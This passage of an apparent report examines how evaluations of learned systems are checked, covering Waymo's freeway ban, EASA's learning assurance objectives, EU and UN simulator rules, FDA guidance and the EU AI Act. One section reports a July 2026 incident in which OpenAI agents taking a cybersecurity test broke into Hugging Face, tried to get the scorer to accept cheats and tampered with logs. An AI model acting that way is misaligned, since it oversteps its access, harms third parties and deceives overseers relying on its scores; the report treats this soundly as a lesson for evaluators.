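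Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo's cars operated in California under a deployment permit from the DMV, which modified the permit to exclude freeways. No safety certificate was involved, so the episode is evidence about a regulator's power to withdraw permission, and only indirectly about whether a test before approval would have predicted the problem.

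Waymo's indefinite withdrawal of its robotaxis from freeways is evidence about how repairs are tested. According to Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026), similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective steps, and Waymo recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles in June. The company presumably checked its changes before sending cars back onto freeways. Cars entered construction zones again anyway, so those checks either missed the remaining fault or didn't cover the situations in which it appeared.

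The good crash record and the freeway ban don't contradict each other. Suppose a driverless car has 80% fewer crashes than a human in ordinary driving, but 100 times as many per mile in construction closures, which make up one mile in every 10,000. Its overall crash rate is then

0.9999 × 0.2 + 0.0001 × 100 ≈ 0.21

of the human rate. The average reduction slips from 80% to 79%, and nobody looking at that figure would suspect a problem. A car that drives into a closure and hits nobody doesn't affect the crash rate at all, even if workers had to jump out of the way.

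Such faults are also likely to recur, because cars with the same software will tend to make the same mistake in the same place. If Waymo opened more freeways, the one mile in 10,000 could become one in 1,000, and the car in the example would then have only about 70% fewer crashes than a human. Closing the freeways may improve the crash rate even though the cars are no safer. A regulator judging such a system needs results for each kind of hazardous situation, including near misses, as well as the average.

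### The July 2026 evaluation incident

Crash statistics are hard for a car to manipulate, but in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test. They were internal models, not approved products, but the incident matters for anyone who relies on evaluation results.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, then investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and concluded that the agents were mainly interested in how the test was scored. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents tried over several days to get the scorer to accept cheats, and how they tried to tamper with logs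 as part of this.

If a system might be able to fool the scorer, repeating the test won't show whether a high score came from doing the tasks or from cheating, because a cheat that works once may work every time. Reading the logs helps only if the system can't alter them. Before trusting a score, a certifier therefore needs evidence that the system couldn't alter the scorer or the logs, and someone should check by hand whether a sample of successful runs did the work.

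## Aviation: what EASA asks of the verification process

EASA, the European aviation regulator, expects companies to check their tests of a learned system as well as the system itself, a step it calls "verification of verification". This step comes near the end of learning assurance, which adapts the usual process for developing aircraft software to systems that learn from data.

### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

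Engineers usually develop aircraft software in a V-shaped process. They work down from requirements for the whole aircraft to requirements for each program, write the code, then work back up, testing each level against its requirements. In a learned system, errors can also enter through the data or the training. Learning assurance is a set of planned steps for finding and correcting those errors, and for showing that the finished model performs well enough on data it hasn't seen.

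EASA's Concept Paper turns the V into a W. In outline, the applicant (the company seeking approval) does the following:

1. It writes the requirements for the learned component and defines its ODD.
2. It collects, labels and checks data, and divides them into training, validation and test sets.
3. It chooses a type of model and a training method, and sets acceptable levels for properties such as stability.
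4. It trains the model, using the validation set to compare versions.
5. It tests the trained model on the test set.
6. It converts the model to run on the aircraft's hardware.
7. It tests the converted version, called the inference model, on the same test set, and then together with the sensors and other equipment.
8. It confirms that the verification was complete and correct, and checks the component's requirements in the whole system.

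The first five steps form the first V and the rest form the second. The model is therefore tested on the test set twice, once as trained and once in the form that will run on the aircraft.

EASA accepts only models that stop learning before they enter service. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it will also initially refuse learned components at the two highest assurance levels, A and B, which cover the functions whose failure would be most dangerous. That excludes the kind of system for which Butler and Finelli showed that testing alone cannot demonstrate the required reliability.

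### Guidance, research and a proposed rule

Issue 2 of the Concept Paper, published in March 2024, is guidance. EASA warns that it is not definitive and that following it does not guarantee approval. EASA may still refer to it in a Certification Review Item, a document about how one applicant will show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA has already done this for several manufacturers' first applications.

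The MLEAP report followed in May 2024. It came out of a two-year research project to find practical ways of meeting the paper's harder objectives. According to EASA, the project had a budget of €1.475 million.

On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, the first step from guidance towards formal rules. According to EASA, it proposes detailed specifications in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AINonline's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the public had three months to comment. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* describes a plan for a second proposal in 2026, which would apply this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

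In September 2026, EASA (2026) listed its recent AI work for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. The list includes the first proposal but no consultation outcome or second proposal, so those were probably still to come. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* (Waller) dates this phase of the agency's work from 2024 to 2027, which leaves time for them.

EASA wrote the Concept Paper as a basis for formal rules, so its objectives will probably carry over in some form. But the paper was written when the AI Act was still a draft, and the proposal responds to the final Act. EASA is also still extending the guidance. Proposed Issue 3, opened for comment until 12 August 2026, would add reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and operations in which the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026).

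### Objectives that affect the evaluation

The Concept Paper numbers its objectives, using the prefix LM for learning, DM for data management and IMP for implementation. Under LM-07, the applicant should show that the training process is reproducible. This means choosing a type of model flexible enough to fit the data, but not so flexible that a slightly different sample would produce a very different model. EASA suggests checking this by training the model repeatedly on different parts of the data.

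LM-11 adds an analysis of how stable the learning algorithm is when some data points change, some labels are wrong or training starts from different random weights. Suppose the makers of the obstacle detector train it ten times with such changes. If the ten versions miss between 1.4% and 1.6% of obstacles, the version they submit is typical. If the range is 1% to 4% and they submit a version that misses only 1%, it may have done so by chance.

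But D'Amour and colleagues showed that models with similar scores can perform differently in stress tests. A separate EASA objective, LM-13, covers testing the trained model in adverse conditions such as snow or fog. An applicant could meet it by testing only the submitted version, and never learn that five of the other nine fail in fog. LM-07 and LM-11 also don't address whether a second laboratory would reach the same verdict on a model, since they concern whether training gives a similar model each time.

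For safety-related systems, EASA wants a test set that shares no data point with the training and validation sets. That rules out exact copies but not necessarily neighbouring frames from the same video. For less critical systems, EASA suggests that it might accept some overlap. This seems unwise, because overlap can inflate scores.

The applicant may also need a new test set if it changes the data or the training after a bad result. EASA doesn't say how many rounds of retesting are too many, so the applicant has to judge when its test set is no longer reliable. The methods for limiting test reuse described earlier could provide a rule for deciding this.

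LM-03 concerns the training environment, meaning the hardware and software used for training. An applicant that wants to rely on this environment in its safety argument should state how much it relies on it and qualify the environment accordingly. Bezzecchi and colleagues say it is preferable to rely on the environment as little as possible and concentrate on the frozen model. In its September 2026 paper, EASA says an AI-based tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, which is much the same view as ISO 26262 takes of software tools for cars. An AI program that labels the detector's test images would therefore need qualification if nobody checked the labels.

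Under IMP-07, the applicant should identify differences between the platform used for training and the one used to verify the inference model, such as different mathematical libraries, and assess their effects. The applicant can skip this if it carries out the complete verification on the target hardware, which is safer because rounding can have a large effect.

Comparing only the two scores would not be enough. The detector might miss 15 of the 1,000 images on the office computer and 15 different ones on board, which would change 30 results without changing the score. EASA expects the applicant to set tolerances for differences between the two models' outputs, which allows an image-by-image comparison. It also acknowledges that existing hardware guidance doesn't cover graphics processors, partly because some don't always process operations in the same order.

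### Verification of verification

Three objectives cover the check on the verification itself.

| Objective | What the applicant should confirm |
|---|---|
| DM-08 | The ODD and the range of possible inputs are right, the data sets meet their requirements, and the test set covers the whole ODD |
| LM-16 | Test procedures and results for the trained model are correct, tests cover every requirement and all pairs of ODD parameters, and stability checks cover the whole ODD |
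| IMP-12 | Test procedures and results for the complete learned component are correct, and tests cover every requirement and all pairs of ODD parameters |

A test procedure can run without error and still not test the requirement, for instance if the detector has to find obstacles at night and the testers use images taken at dusk. A result can also be wrong, for instance if the report lists 12 misses and the log shows 21. When a result differs from what the testers expected, the applicant has to justify the discrepancy. To check coverage of the requirements, someone can list them all and look for any without a test.

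DM-08 also makes applicants revisit decisions from the start of the project. For example, testing may show that glare from wet ground, which the ODD left out, matters a great deal. The applicant then has to reconsider the ODD and probably collect more images. Applicants can finish the data check only after verifying the inference model on the target hardware, but EASA doesn't expect them to leave these checks until the end.

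These checks would catch many of the errors described in earlier sections. A reviewer who compared τ-bench's reference answers with the airline's policy, for example, would have found the contradictions. The checks are less likely to catch a test that looks correct in the documents but is too weak. Many of the attacks that Zimmermann and colleagues examined would have looked adequate in a table of requirements and tests. None of the activities listed under the three objectives involves planting a fault to see whether the tests find it.

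EASA does use that idea in its guidance on data. One method it describes uses a program to estimate how likely a data set is to come from the intended conditions of use. The program has to give a high probability to data that do and a low one to data that don't.

All three objectives apply to the applicant, so the applicant is the first to check its own tests. The Concept Paper calls for quality assurance "with the required independence level", and EASA can review the evidence, but an outside laboratory doesn't have to repeat the tests.

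### Covering all pairs of conditions

Suppose the makers adapt the obstacle detector for taxiing aircraft, and its ODD has three parameters with two values each: day or night, dry or rainy, and asphalt or concrete. These give eight combinations, but four are enough to include every pair of values from different parameters.

| Test condition | Light | Weather | Surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Asphalt |
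| 2 | Day | Rain | Concrete |
| 3 | Night | Dry | Concrete |
| 4 | Night | Rain | Asphalt |

Condition 4 combines night and rain, condition 2 combines rain and concrete, and condition 3 combines night and concrete. The other nine pairs also appear once each. The reduction in test conditions grows quickly with more parameters. Ten parameters with two values each have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen conditions include every pair.

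Testing in the four conditions would reveal a detector that fails whenever it is night and raining, but not one that fails only at night, in rain and on concrete, where wet ground might reflect the runway lights. A detector that missed every obstacle in this combination and none elsewhere would pass the test, but would miss one obstacle in eight in use if all eight combinations were equally common. Pair coverage works well when failures depend on one or two factors, but a network responds to the whole image at once, so there is no obvious reason for its failures to depend on only one or two.

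LM-16 and IMP-12 set no minimum number of images. One image in each condition would cover all the pairs but give almost no information about the miss rate. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below 2% in each condition takes about 150 images per condition, or 600 in all, even if the detector misses nothing.

The applicant also has to divide continuous parameters into ranges. If it divides visibility into "above 1,000 metres" and "below 1,000 metres", it may cover every pair without testing the detector at 200 metres. The applicant must identify any impossible combinations before claiming full coverage.

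Covering all the pairs can conflict with making the test set representative. If only 1% of taxiing happens at night in rain, a representative set of 1,000 images includes about ten from those conditions. That proportion is correct for estimating the average miss rate, but ten images are far too few to judge performance on a rainy night. The applicant could add more such images, report their results separately, and weight each condition in the average by how common it is.

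### Bounds on performance with new data

Under LM-04, the applicant should provide a generalisation bound, a limit on how much the model's error in use may differ from its error on the training data. The bound comes with a probability, because it depends on which data the applicant happened to collect. One formula that EASA gives says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

gap < √((d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

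Here *n* is the number of training examples and *d* is the VC dimension of the model family, the largest number of examples that the family could sort into two classes in every possible way. A more flexible family has a higher VC dimension, so it can fit chance patterns in the data more easily and needs more examples.

With a VC dimension of 1,000, 100,000 training images and δ at 5%, the formula limits the gap to 23 percentage points. That bound is too loose to be useful for a detector with a 2% limit on misses. Reducing the bound to two points would take about 27 million images. With a VC dimension of one million and one million images, the bound would be 83 points.

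EASA acknowledges that bounds for large models are often too loose without an unreasonable amount of training data, and offers bounds from the testing phase as an alternative. These don't depend on the model's complexity, but they require a large test set. The earlier confidence bound of 1.94% for a detector that misses 12 of 1,000 images is of this kind, and it is far more informative than the formula above.

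Under LM-14, the applicant then checks the bound against the test set. Suppose the detector misses 0.5% of obstacles in its training data and the applicant claims a gap of at most one percentage point. A miss rate of 1.2% on the test set would be consistent with the claim, while 3% would be strong evidence against it. But almost no test result could contradict a bound of 83 percentage points, so confirming it would show almost nothing.

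The contractors for EASA's MLEAP project tried several kinds of bound on small examples and then on aviation systems. The MLEAP report finds that the bounds could be precise for moderately sized networks but were inconclusive for deep ones. Some measures related to the size of a network's weights were even better for networks that generalised worse. The contractors recommend supplementing bounds with statistical tests, simulation and analysis of individual errors. An applicant with a deep network will have to rely on those methods for most of the evidence.

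### Which methods suit which properties

MLEAP also compared three groups of methods. Statistical methods measure performance on test data, and formal methods prove properties mathematically. Empirical methods depend partly on human judgement and include field trials, benchmarks and expert review of outputs.

| Property | Empirical | Statistical | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the training algorithm | Not suitable | Suitable | Not suitable, because the algorithm is probably too large |
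| Stability of the trained model | Usable, with limited confidence | Suitable | Suitable |
| Robustness in corner cases | For very specific catastrophic scenarios | Suitable | Usable with statistical methods |
| Relevance (which parts of an input affect the output) | Expert judgement | Not suitable | Suitable with empirical methods |
| Reachability (whether the system can get into a given state) | Not suitable | Not suitable | Suitable |
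| Use on a large scale | Needs people | Possible by sampling | Possible only near particular inputs |

The contractors call the table an a priori assessment, so it records their judgement of the methods rather than the results of an experimental comparison. They mainly advise combining methods, because statistical tests can sample widely but can't rule out a failure between the sampled points, and a proof can cover every point only in a small region of the ODD.

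The project applied its methods to three aviation tasks, including transcribing air traffic controllers' spoken instructions and finding damage, such as dents and lightning strikes, in images of aircraft. The target for transcription was at most 10% of words wrong, despite background noise and accents that included French and Chinese. An average word error rate is a weak basis for a safety verdict, because one wrong word in a ten-word instruction could be the altitude. The contractors' methods for judging whether data are complete gave useful results on images and tables but not on the speech data.

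The third task was ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid collisions. Engineers have already calculated its advice and stored it in large tables, which the network has to reproduce. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that the tables for this family of systems are too big for current certified aircraft hardware, and that neural networks alone can't compress them without errors. This system is unusually easy to evaluate because the tester has a reference answer for every table entry and can in principle check them all, whereas no such table exists for photographs of runways.

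### The draft industry standard and the FAA

Aviation regulators often rely on industry standards for the details of compliance. The planned standard for learned systems is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE International, has worked on the subject since 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft that August, and SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE (2026) still listed the standard as under development in its annual report that month. EUROCAE's *WG-114* gives June 2027 as the target for a supporting document.

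The draft shares EASA's W-shaped process and its concept of learning assurance. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B. The draft also includes a check that the trained model keeps its performance when engineers move it to the aircraft's hardware or software. Engineers have to do this check after putting the pieces of software or hardware together, because they can't do it on each piece separately.

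The FAA, the American regulator, began with individual projects rather than general guidance. Its first notable case was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing a slower calculation. Collins chose a level D function, so that a wrong answer would do little harm and the pilot could ignore it. The company described the network, its ODD, the training data and the test results. The FAA then agreed on a method of compliance in an Issue Paper, a document for resolving new certification questions. One of Bezzecchi's co-authors works for Collins, so this account of a successful precedent comes partly from the applicant.

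The FAA is concerned that the draft standard puts too much weight on the development process and too little on the finished model. It wants applicants to set requirements for six characteristics and show that the deployed system meets them. The six characteristics are how closely outputs match the expected ones, how the model behaves inside and outside its ODD, its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small changes in input, and whether the data cover all valid inputs.

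The two approaches differ in emphasis, since EASA also wants test results from the inference model. Each partly makes up for the other's weakness. A company can document every step of its process and still produce a poor model. It can also report a low expected error with high confidence when the reference answers are wrong, and finding that out requires examining how the company built the test.

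### Cost and feasibility

Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that if the two regulators don't agree on a process, companies will have to certify the same system twice, and that the cost would probably keep learned systems out of aircraft. All three work for aerospace manufacturers, and they give no figures. They propose that the regulators accept each other's findings under an existing agreement between the United States and the EU, and run joint pilot projects. This would remove duplicated work, but companies would still have to pay to meet the objectives once.

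EASA's answer to that cost is that the effort should be proportionate to the risk and to how far people rely on the system. This is reasonable but hard to assess, because EASA planned only a "light" impact assessment in *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the new rules. Proportionality also has limits, because being a small part of a larger system does not lower a learned component's assurance level.

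Some verification work has to be repeated if an approved system is changed or used elsewhere. The Concept Paper gives the example of a function approved for one airport that the applicant wants to use at another. The applicant would have to revisit the generalisation bound, the tests and the stability analysis, but not the choice of model. If the applicant only moves the model to a new processor, it has to repeat the implementation objectives but not the learning objectives. DM-08, the check on the ODD and the data, applies in both cases.

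Another objection, from Werner and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center, is that EASA sets objectives without specifying the tools and methods for meeting them. Their framework helps applicants define an ODD in more detail, but it addresses only seven objectives, none of which concerns testing the model. The US report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) also describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

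Leaving methods open is reasonable while they are changing quickly, and EASA expects research and industry standards to fill in the details. This works for objectives that companies can already meet, such as separating test data from training data or repeating the tests on the target hardware. It works less well for LM-04, for which MLEAP found no method that was conclusive for deep networks. Until someone finds one, EASA could accept a bound calculated from a large, fresh test set, which the Concept Paper already allows.

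## Road vehicles, medical devices and the EU AI Act

Much of the evidence for a driverless car comes from simulated driving, so EU law requires manufacturers to test the simulator as well as the car. The rules for medical devices and for high-risk AI in general deal with other parts of the evaluation. They also differ in legal force and in who checks the evidence.

| Rule or scheme | Status in December 2026 | Who checks the test evidence |
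|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 on driverless vehicles | Law | A national type-approval authority |
| UN regulation on automated driving | Draft, open to objections until the end of January 2027 | A type-approval authority |
| UN global technical regulation on automated driving | A template that countries may turn into national rules | Depends on the country |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Not binding | FDA reviewers |
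| Article 15 of the EU AI Act | Law, with duties starting in December 2027 and August 2028 | The provider itself or an outside assessor, depending on the system |
| TÜV AUSTRIA's scheme | Voluntary | The company's auditors |

### How EU law checks a driving simulator

A manufacturer in the EU needs type approval from a national authority before it can sell a new kind of vehicle. Regulation 2022/1426 sets the conditions for approving vehicles that drive themselves. The manufacturer may use simulation to support its case, especially for situations that are hard to stage on a track. Simulation can't replace the physical tests that the regulation lists, such as stopping for a stationary pedestrian who becomes visible only when the car in front swerves.

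Before the authority accepts simulated results, the manufacturer has to define how it intends to use its simulator and show that the simulator is credible for that use. For example, the makers of the obstacle detector might want to show that their car, driving at 50 kilometres per hour on dry roads, stops before it reaches a pedestrian. They would describe the simulator, what its models leave out and how closely it has to match reality, then list the scenarios in which they will check it and the limits of each. Simulated results count only under the conditions covered by the finished assessment, so checks on dry roads would not support a claim about wet ones. As with the ISO 26262 rules for software tools, the amount of scrutiny depends on how badly people could be hurt and how much the results influence the car's design.

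Next, the manufacturer must justify its confidence in the team that validates the simulator and the team that uses it, for instance by documenting their training. The authority apparently may not overrule the manufacturer's opinion of its own staff, although the wording is clumsy. This step can therefore confirm that the manufacturer has a process for training people, but is less likely to reveal that the staff are bad at the job.

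The manufacturer then documents which measurements it used to build and check the models, how good those measurements are, and whether they cover everything the simulator is meant to reproduce. It must store every simulator version that produced results for certification and be able to trace each result to its version. If a model includes randomness, the manufacturer has to measure how much its results vary and be able to replay any run exactly. A simulator that gave unexplained differences between identical runs, as researchers found in CARLA, would not meet this requirement.

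The manufacturer also checks the software for programming and rounding errors, and changes the inputs slightly to see which ones affect the results most. For a car braking from 50 kilometres per hour, 5% less grip adds more than half a metre to the stopping distance, so the makers in the example should measure grip carefully.

The manufacturer then compares the simulation with physical tests. It chooses what to compare, such as the moment when braking starts, and how closely the simulated and real figures have to agree. Suppose it repeats 30 simulated stops with a real car on a track. On average, the real car stops 0.3 metres further on than the simulated one, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.4 metres.

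Finally, the manufacturer estimates the uncertainty in the simulated results and adds a safety margin if necessary. If the differences in the example follow a normal distribution, the real car has a 4% chance of hitting a pedestrian when the simulated car stops one metre short. Reducing that chance to one in 1,000 would require the simulated car to stop about 1.5 metres short. The regulation distinguishes between uncertainty that better knowledge can reduce and uncertainty that it can't. The manufacturer could correct the average error of 0.3 metres by improving the model, which would reduce the margin to about 1.2 metres. The rest might come from variations in the tyres and the road surface, which no model can remove. Thirty tests give only rough estimates of the average error and the spread, so the true margin should be somewhat larger.

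This procedure addresses many of the ways a simulator can mislead, but it leaves important choices to the manufacturer. The manufacturer sets, and must justify, the threshold for how closely the simulator must match reality, and may validate parts of the simulator separately. Separate validation is risky for a learned system, because a simulator can reproduce braking accurately and still show pedestrians at dusk more clearly than a real camera would. The detector would then find simulated pedestrians sooner than real ones.

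### The authority's checks before and after approval

The authority reviews the manufacturer's account of the simulator and can choose to run physical tests to check it. It also spot-checks the wider safety argument. In these checks, it must confirm that the manufacturer's validation plans are "robust enough to demonstrate safety", for instance by covering a reasonable range of scenarios, and that the manufacturer has carried them out. The regulation sets no figure for reasonable coverage, so two authorities could disagree about the same plan.

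The authority also has the car tested for how it reacts to simulated faults, such as a false signal sent to one of its units. Unlike the planted-fault tests described earlier, this shows whether the car copes with a fault, not whether the manufacturer's tests would have found one.

After approval, the manufacturer has to report every year on how its vehicles perform and show that their safety is consistent with what it and the authority found before the vehicles went on sale. This directly checks the evaluation. If the simulations predicted one emergency stop in 10,000 kilometres and the fleet makes five over the same distance, the simulator or its scenarios were probably wrong, even if nobody has been hurt. But the manufacturer compiles the report, and a car that fails to detect a hazard may leave no record of it.

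*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) left the simulator rules unchanged but added requirements for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at up to 30 kilometres per hour. It is part of a move from small series, which are limited to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year, to unlimited numbers. The authority sets the pass and fail criteria.

A weakness of one of the new tests is that the manufacturer specifies the object the car must stop for. The tester puts this "smallest relevant object" in the car's path, on ramps and behind curves, and checks that the car stops. The European Commission defines the object as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. If a system can't detect a crawling toddler, its maker could specify an older child, and the car would pass without being tested with a toddler. The authority can prevent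 this by requiring extra scenarios, but only if it notices the omission.

### The UN rules on automated driving

The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations has developed two sets of rules with largely the same technical content. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN Regulation is for places that use type approval, such as the EU and Japan. It binds those that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation (GTR) also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, but it has no force until a country adopts it.

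The forum approved both the UN Regulation and the GTR in June 2026. The official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, calls the UN Regulation a draft and gives countries six months to object. It will become binding at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of the parties to the agreement disagree. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) expected both to enter into force in about a month, which is wrong for the UN Regulation. The forum established the GTR on 24 June with the votes of 12 parties, including the United States, China and the EU, according to *ADS* (2026), a page on the vehicle-rules website GlobalAutoRegs. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, explains that each party is then expected to start adopting the GTR or explain in writing why it can't.

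Both sets of rules require a safety case, a structured argument in which the manufacturer makes claims about the vehicle's safety and supports them with evidence. The vehicle must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports a Japanese official's explanation that the rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring of vehicles in use than on strict pass-or-fail test methods.

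Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that the manufacturer also has to show that its track tests, road tests and simulations are credible. This goes further than the EU's simulator rules, and it makes sense because a track test can also mislead, for example if its dummy pedestrians are easier to detect than real ones. A late change, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain, the set of linked programs that produces the simulated results.

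The assessor then carries out or requests confirmatory tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a European Commission proposal would let the assessor choose scenarios inside, at the edge of or outside the system's ODD, based on the claims in the safety case. GlobalAutoRegs also reports an SAE International proposal under which these tests are meant to verify the accuracy of the manufacturer's own testing. If the manufacturer's simulator predicts a two-metre gap to a cyclist and the assessor measures half a metre, the car has avoided the cyclist but the simulator has failed its check, which an assessor who recorded only collisions would miss.

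The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers in the United States, supports the GTR but objects to the simulator requirements. It calls them extremely prescriptive, because they extend to the qualifications of individual staff, and complains that they include no benchmark for sufficient validation. It also points out that nobody has defined how safely a competent and careful human drives. The lack of a benchmark is a real problem, because manufacturers can't tell when they have done enough validation, but developers could tune their cars to a fixed list of tests. The staff requirement is reasonable, because someone who doesn't know a simulator's limits can easily misread its results.

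Flexible criteria create a further risk under the UN Regulation. If one authority accepts a safety case that another would reject, a manufacturer can apply to the more lenient one, and the other countries must recognise the approval. Authorities could measure how much their verdicts differ by independently assessing the same safety case, as laboratories do in proficiency testing. More guidance may also help authorities apply the rules consistently, which is the aim of a draft described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). A revised version is due in September 2026.

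Checks on simulators are also spreading to other vehicle rules. The UN regulation on driver assistance contains similar principles (EUR-Lex). Regulators are discussing whether simulation could replace physical tests more widely, but they have yet to agree on levels of credibility, safety margins and the qualifications that authorities need, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600

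ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is one of two voluntary standards that give manufacturers more detail on what counts as good evidence. It covers AI in road vehicles. A manufacturer that follows it would have to argue that the learned component is safe enough, and specify, verify and maintain its data sets much as it would software. For example, the manufacturer would have to state what its test images should contain before checking whether they do.

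UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, concerns the safety case as a whole. It lists topics that the safety case should cover and calls for an independent assessment, but sets no pass mark for driving. Under the standard, manufacturers should also monitor safety performance indicators, which measure whether claims in the safety case still hold. For example, if one claim is that the car detects 99.9% of pedestrians from at least 30 metres away, the manufacturer could track how often its cars first detect a pedestrian at a shorter distance. Too many late detections would cast doubt on the claim and the test behind it before anyone is hit.

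### Medical devices in the United States

The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, published in January 2025, sets out what manufacturers should submit about an AI-enabled device, including how they tested it. FDA guidance isn't binding, even when final, so a manufacturer may use another method if it can justify the choice. FDA reviewers usually judge the evidence from documents rather than repeating the tests.

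The draft recommends that test data be independent of the data used for training and tuning, for instance by coming from different hospitals. Suppose a program detects broken bones on X-rays, and one hospital uses a portable machine for its most badly injured patients. A network trained there may learn to recognise the machine's images and report more fractures on them. It would then do badly at a hospital that uses portable machines for everybody. Testing it on new patients from the original hospital wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would still score well on them, but testing it on data from other hospitals probably would.

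The FDA calls the reference answers in a test the reference standard, meaning the best available evidence of each patient's true condition. Manufacturers should explain how they established it, including who the experts were, how they settled disagreements and how much uncertainty remains. These details can decide whether a device passes. Suppose the program is right about 95% of X-rays, and each radiologist is right about 90%. If all their errors are independent, the program will agree with a single radiologist on 86% of the images. A majority of three radiologists is right about 97% of the time, and the program will agree with that majority on 92.5%. With a pass mark of 90%, the same program fails against one radiologist and passes against three. (Radiologists tend to miss the same faint fractures, so the real benefit of a panel is smaller.)

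The draft also covers repeatability and reproducibility. The manufacturer of a program that measures tumours could test repeatability by scanning the same patients twice on one machine, and reproducibility by scanning them on different machines with different operators. If repeated measurements of an unchanged tumour have a standard deviation of 5%, two of them will differ by more than about 14% only one time in 20. A doctor who measures a 10% increase between two scans therefore can't tell whether the tumour has grown. Comparing each scan with the reference standard only once could miss this problem, because the errors might cancel out in the average.

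These studies are about the device. The FDA also wants confidence intervals, which are better evidence of whether the evaluation would give the same verdict on another sample of patients, provided the patients are representative.

### Fixing the test before the update

A manufacturer that wants to update its device repeatedly can ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan. The law provides for these plans, but the FDA's detailed recommendations for them are guidance. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one.

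The test for later versions is therefore fixed before those versions exist. For the X-ray program, the plan might specify which hospitals will supply test images, how radiologists will label them, and that the lower confidence bound for the share of fractures found must be at least 90%. If the bound for a new version is only 88%, the manufacturer can't reduce the requirement to 87% and release that version under the plan.

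But a fixed test can become outdated. A retrained network may develop a weakness that nobody considered when writing the plan, such as missing fractures near metal implants. It can still pass every planned test, and the manufacturer can then release the update, normally without the FDA reviewing the results first. If the manufacturer tests each version on the same patients, it also risks the overfitting that Feng and colleagues measured. A good plan would limit the reuse of test data and require extra tests if doctors report a new kind of error.

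### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Providers, the companies that develop the systems or put their names on them, must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The article doesn't specify what level is appropriate or how to measure it, but it requires the European Commission to work with measurement institutes and other organisations to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

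Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand, and the required technical documentation includes signed and dated test reports. These duties make it harder to change the threshold later, but they don't require anyone to plant a fault to see whether the tests detect it, or to show that another laboratory gets the same result.

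For most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, the provider does the assessment itself. A notified body, which is an outside organisation appointed by a national government, must assess some biometric systems and many regulated products. Cars and aircraft are mostly exempt from these direct duties because the EU regulates them under separate laws.

These duties have not started yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment to the Act moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need a safety assessment under other EU laws.

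The delay gives standards bodies more time to supply the missing methods. The main draft standard for this purpose is prEN 18229-2. AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, expects it to become the foundational standard for assessing accuracy and robustness. If the EU formally recognises it, authorities will presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers, so a weak test in the standard would become the accepted way to comply.

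### A robustness test from Spain

Until that standard is ready, AESIA offers a non-binding guide to robustness, written as part of Spain's pilot programme for the Act. One of its examples is a system that detects false complaints. The main danger is that a few words could make the system classify a genuine complaint as false, so nobody acts on it.

To test for this, the provider selects equal numbers of true and false complaints. It makes new versions of each by replacing a random 5% of the words with others from a broad list of Spanish words, and measures how the system's output varies. If the system gives the same answer for 300 versions of a complaint, the provider can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that fewer than 1% of such random changes would alter its answer for that complaint.

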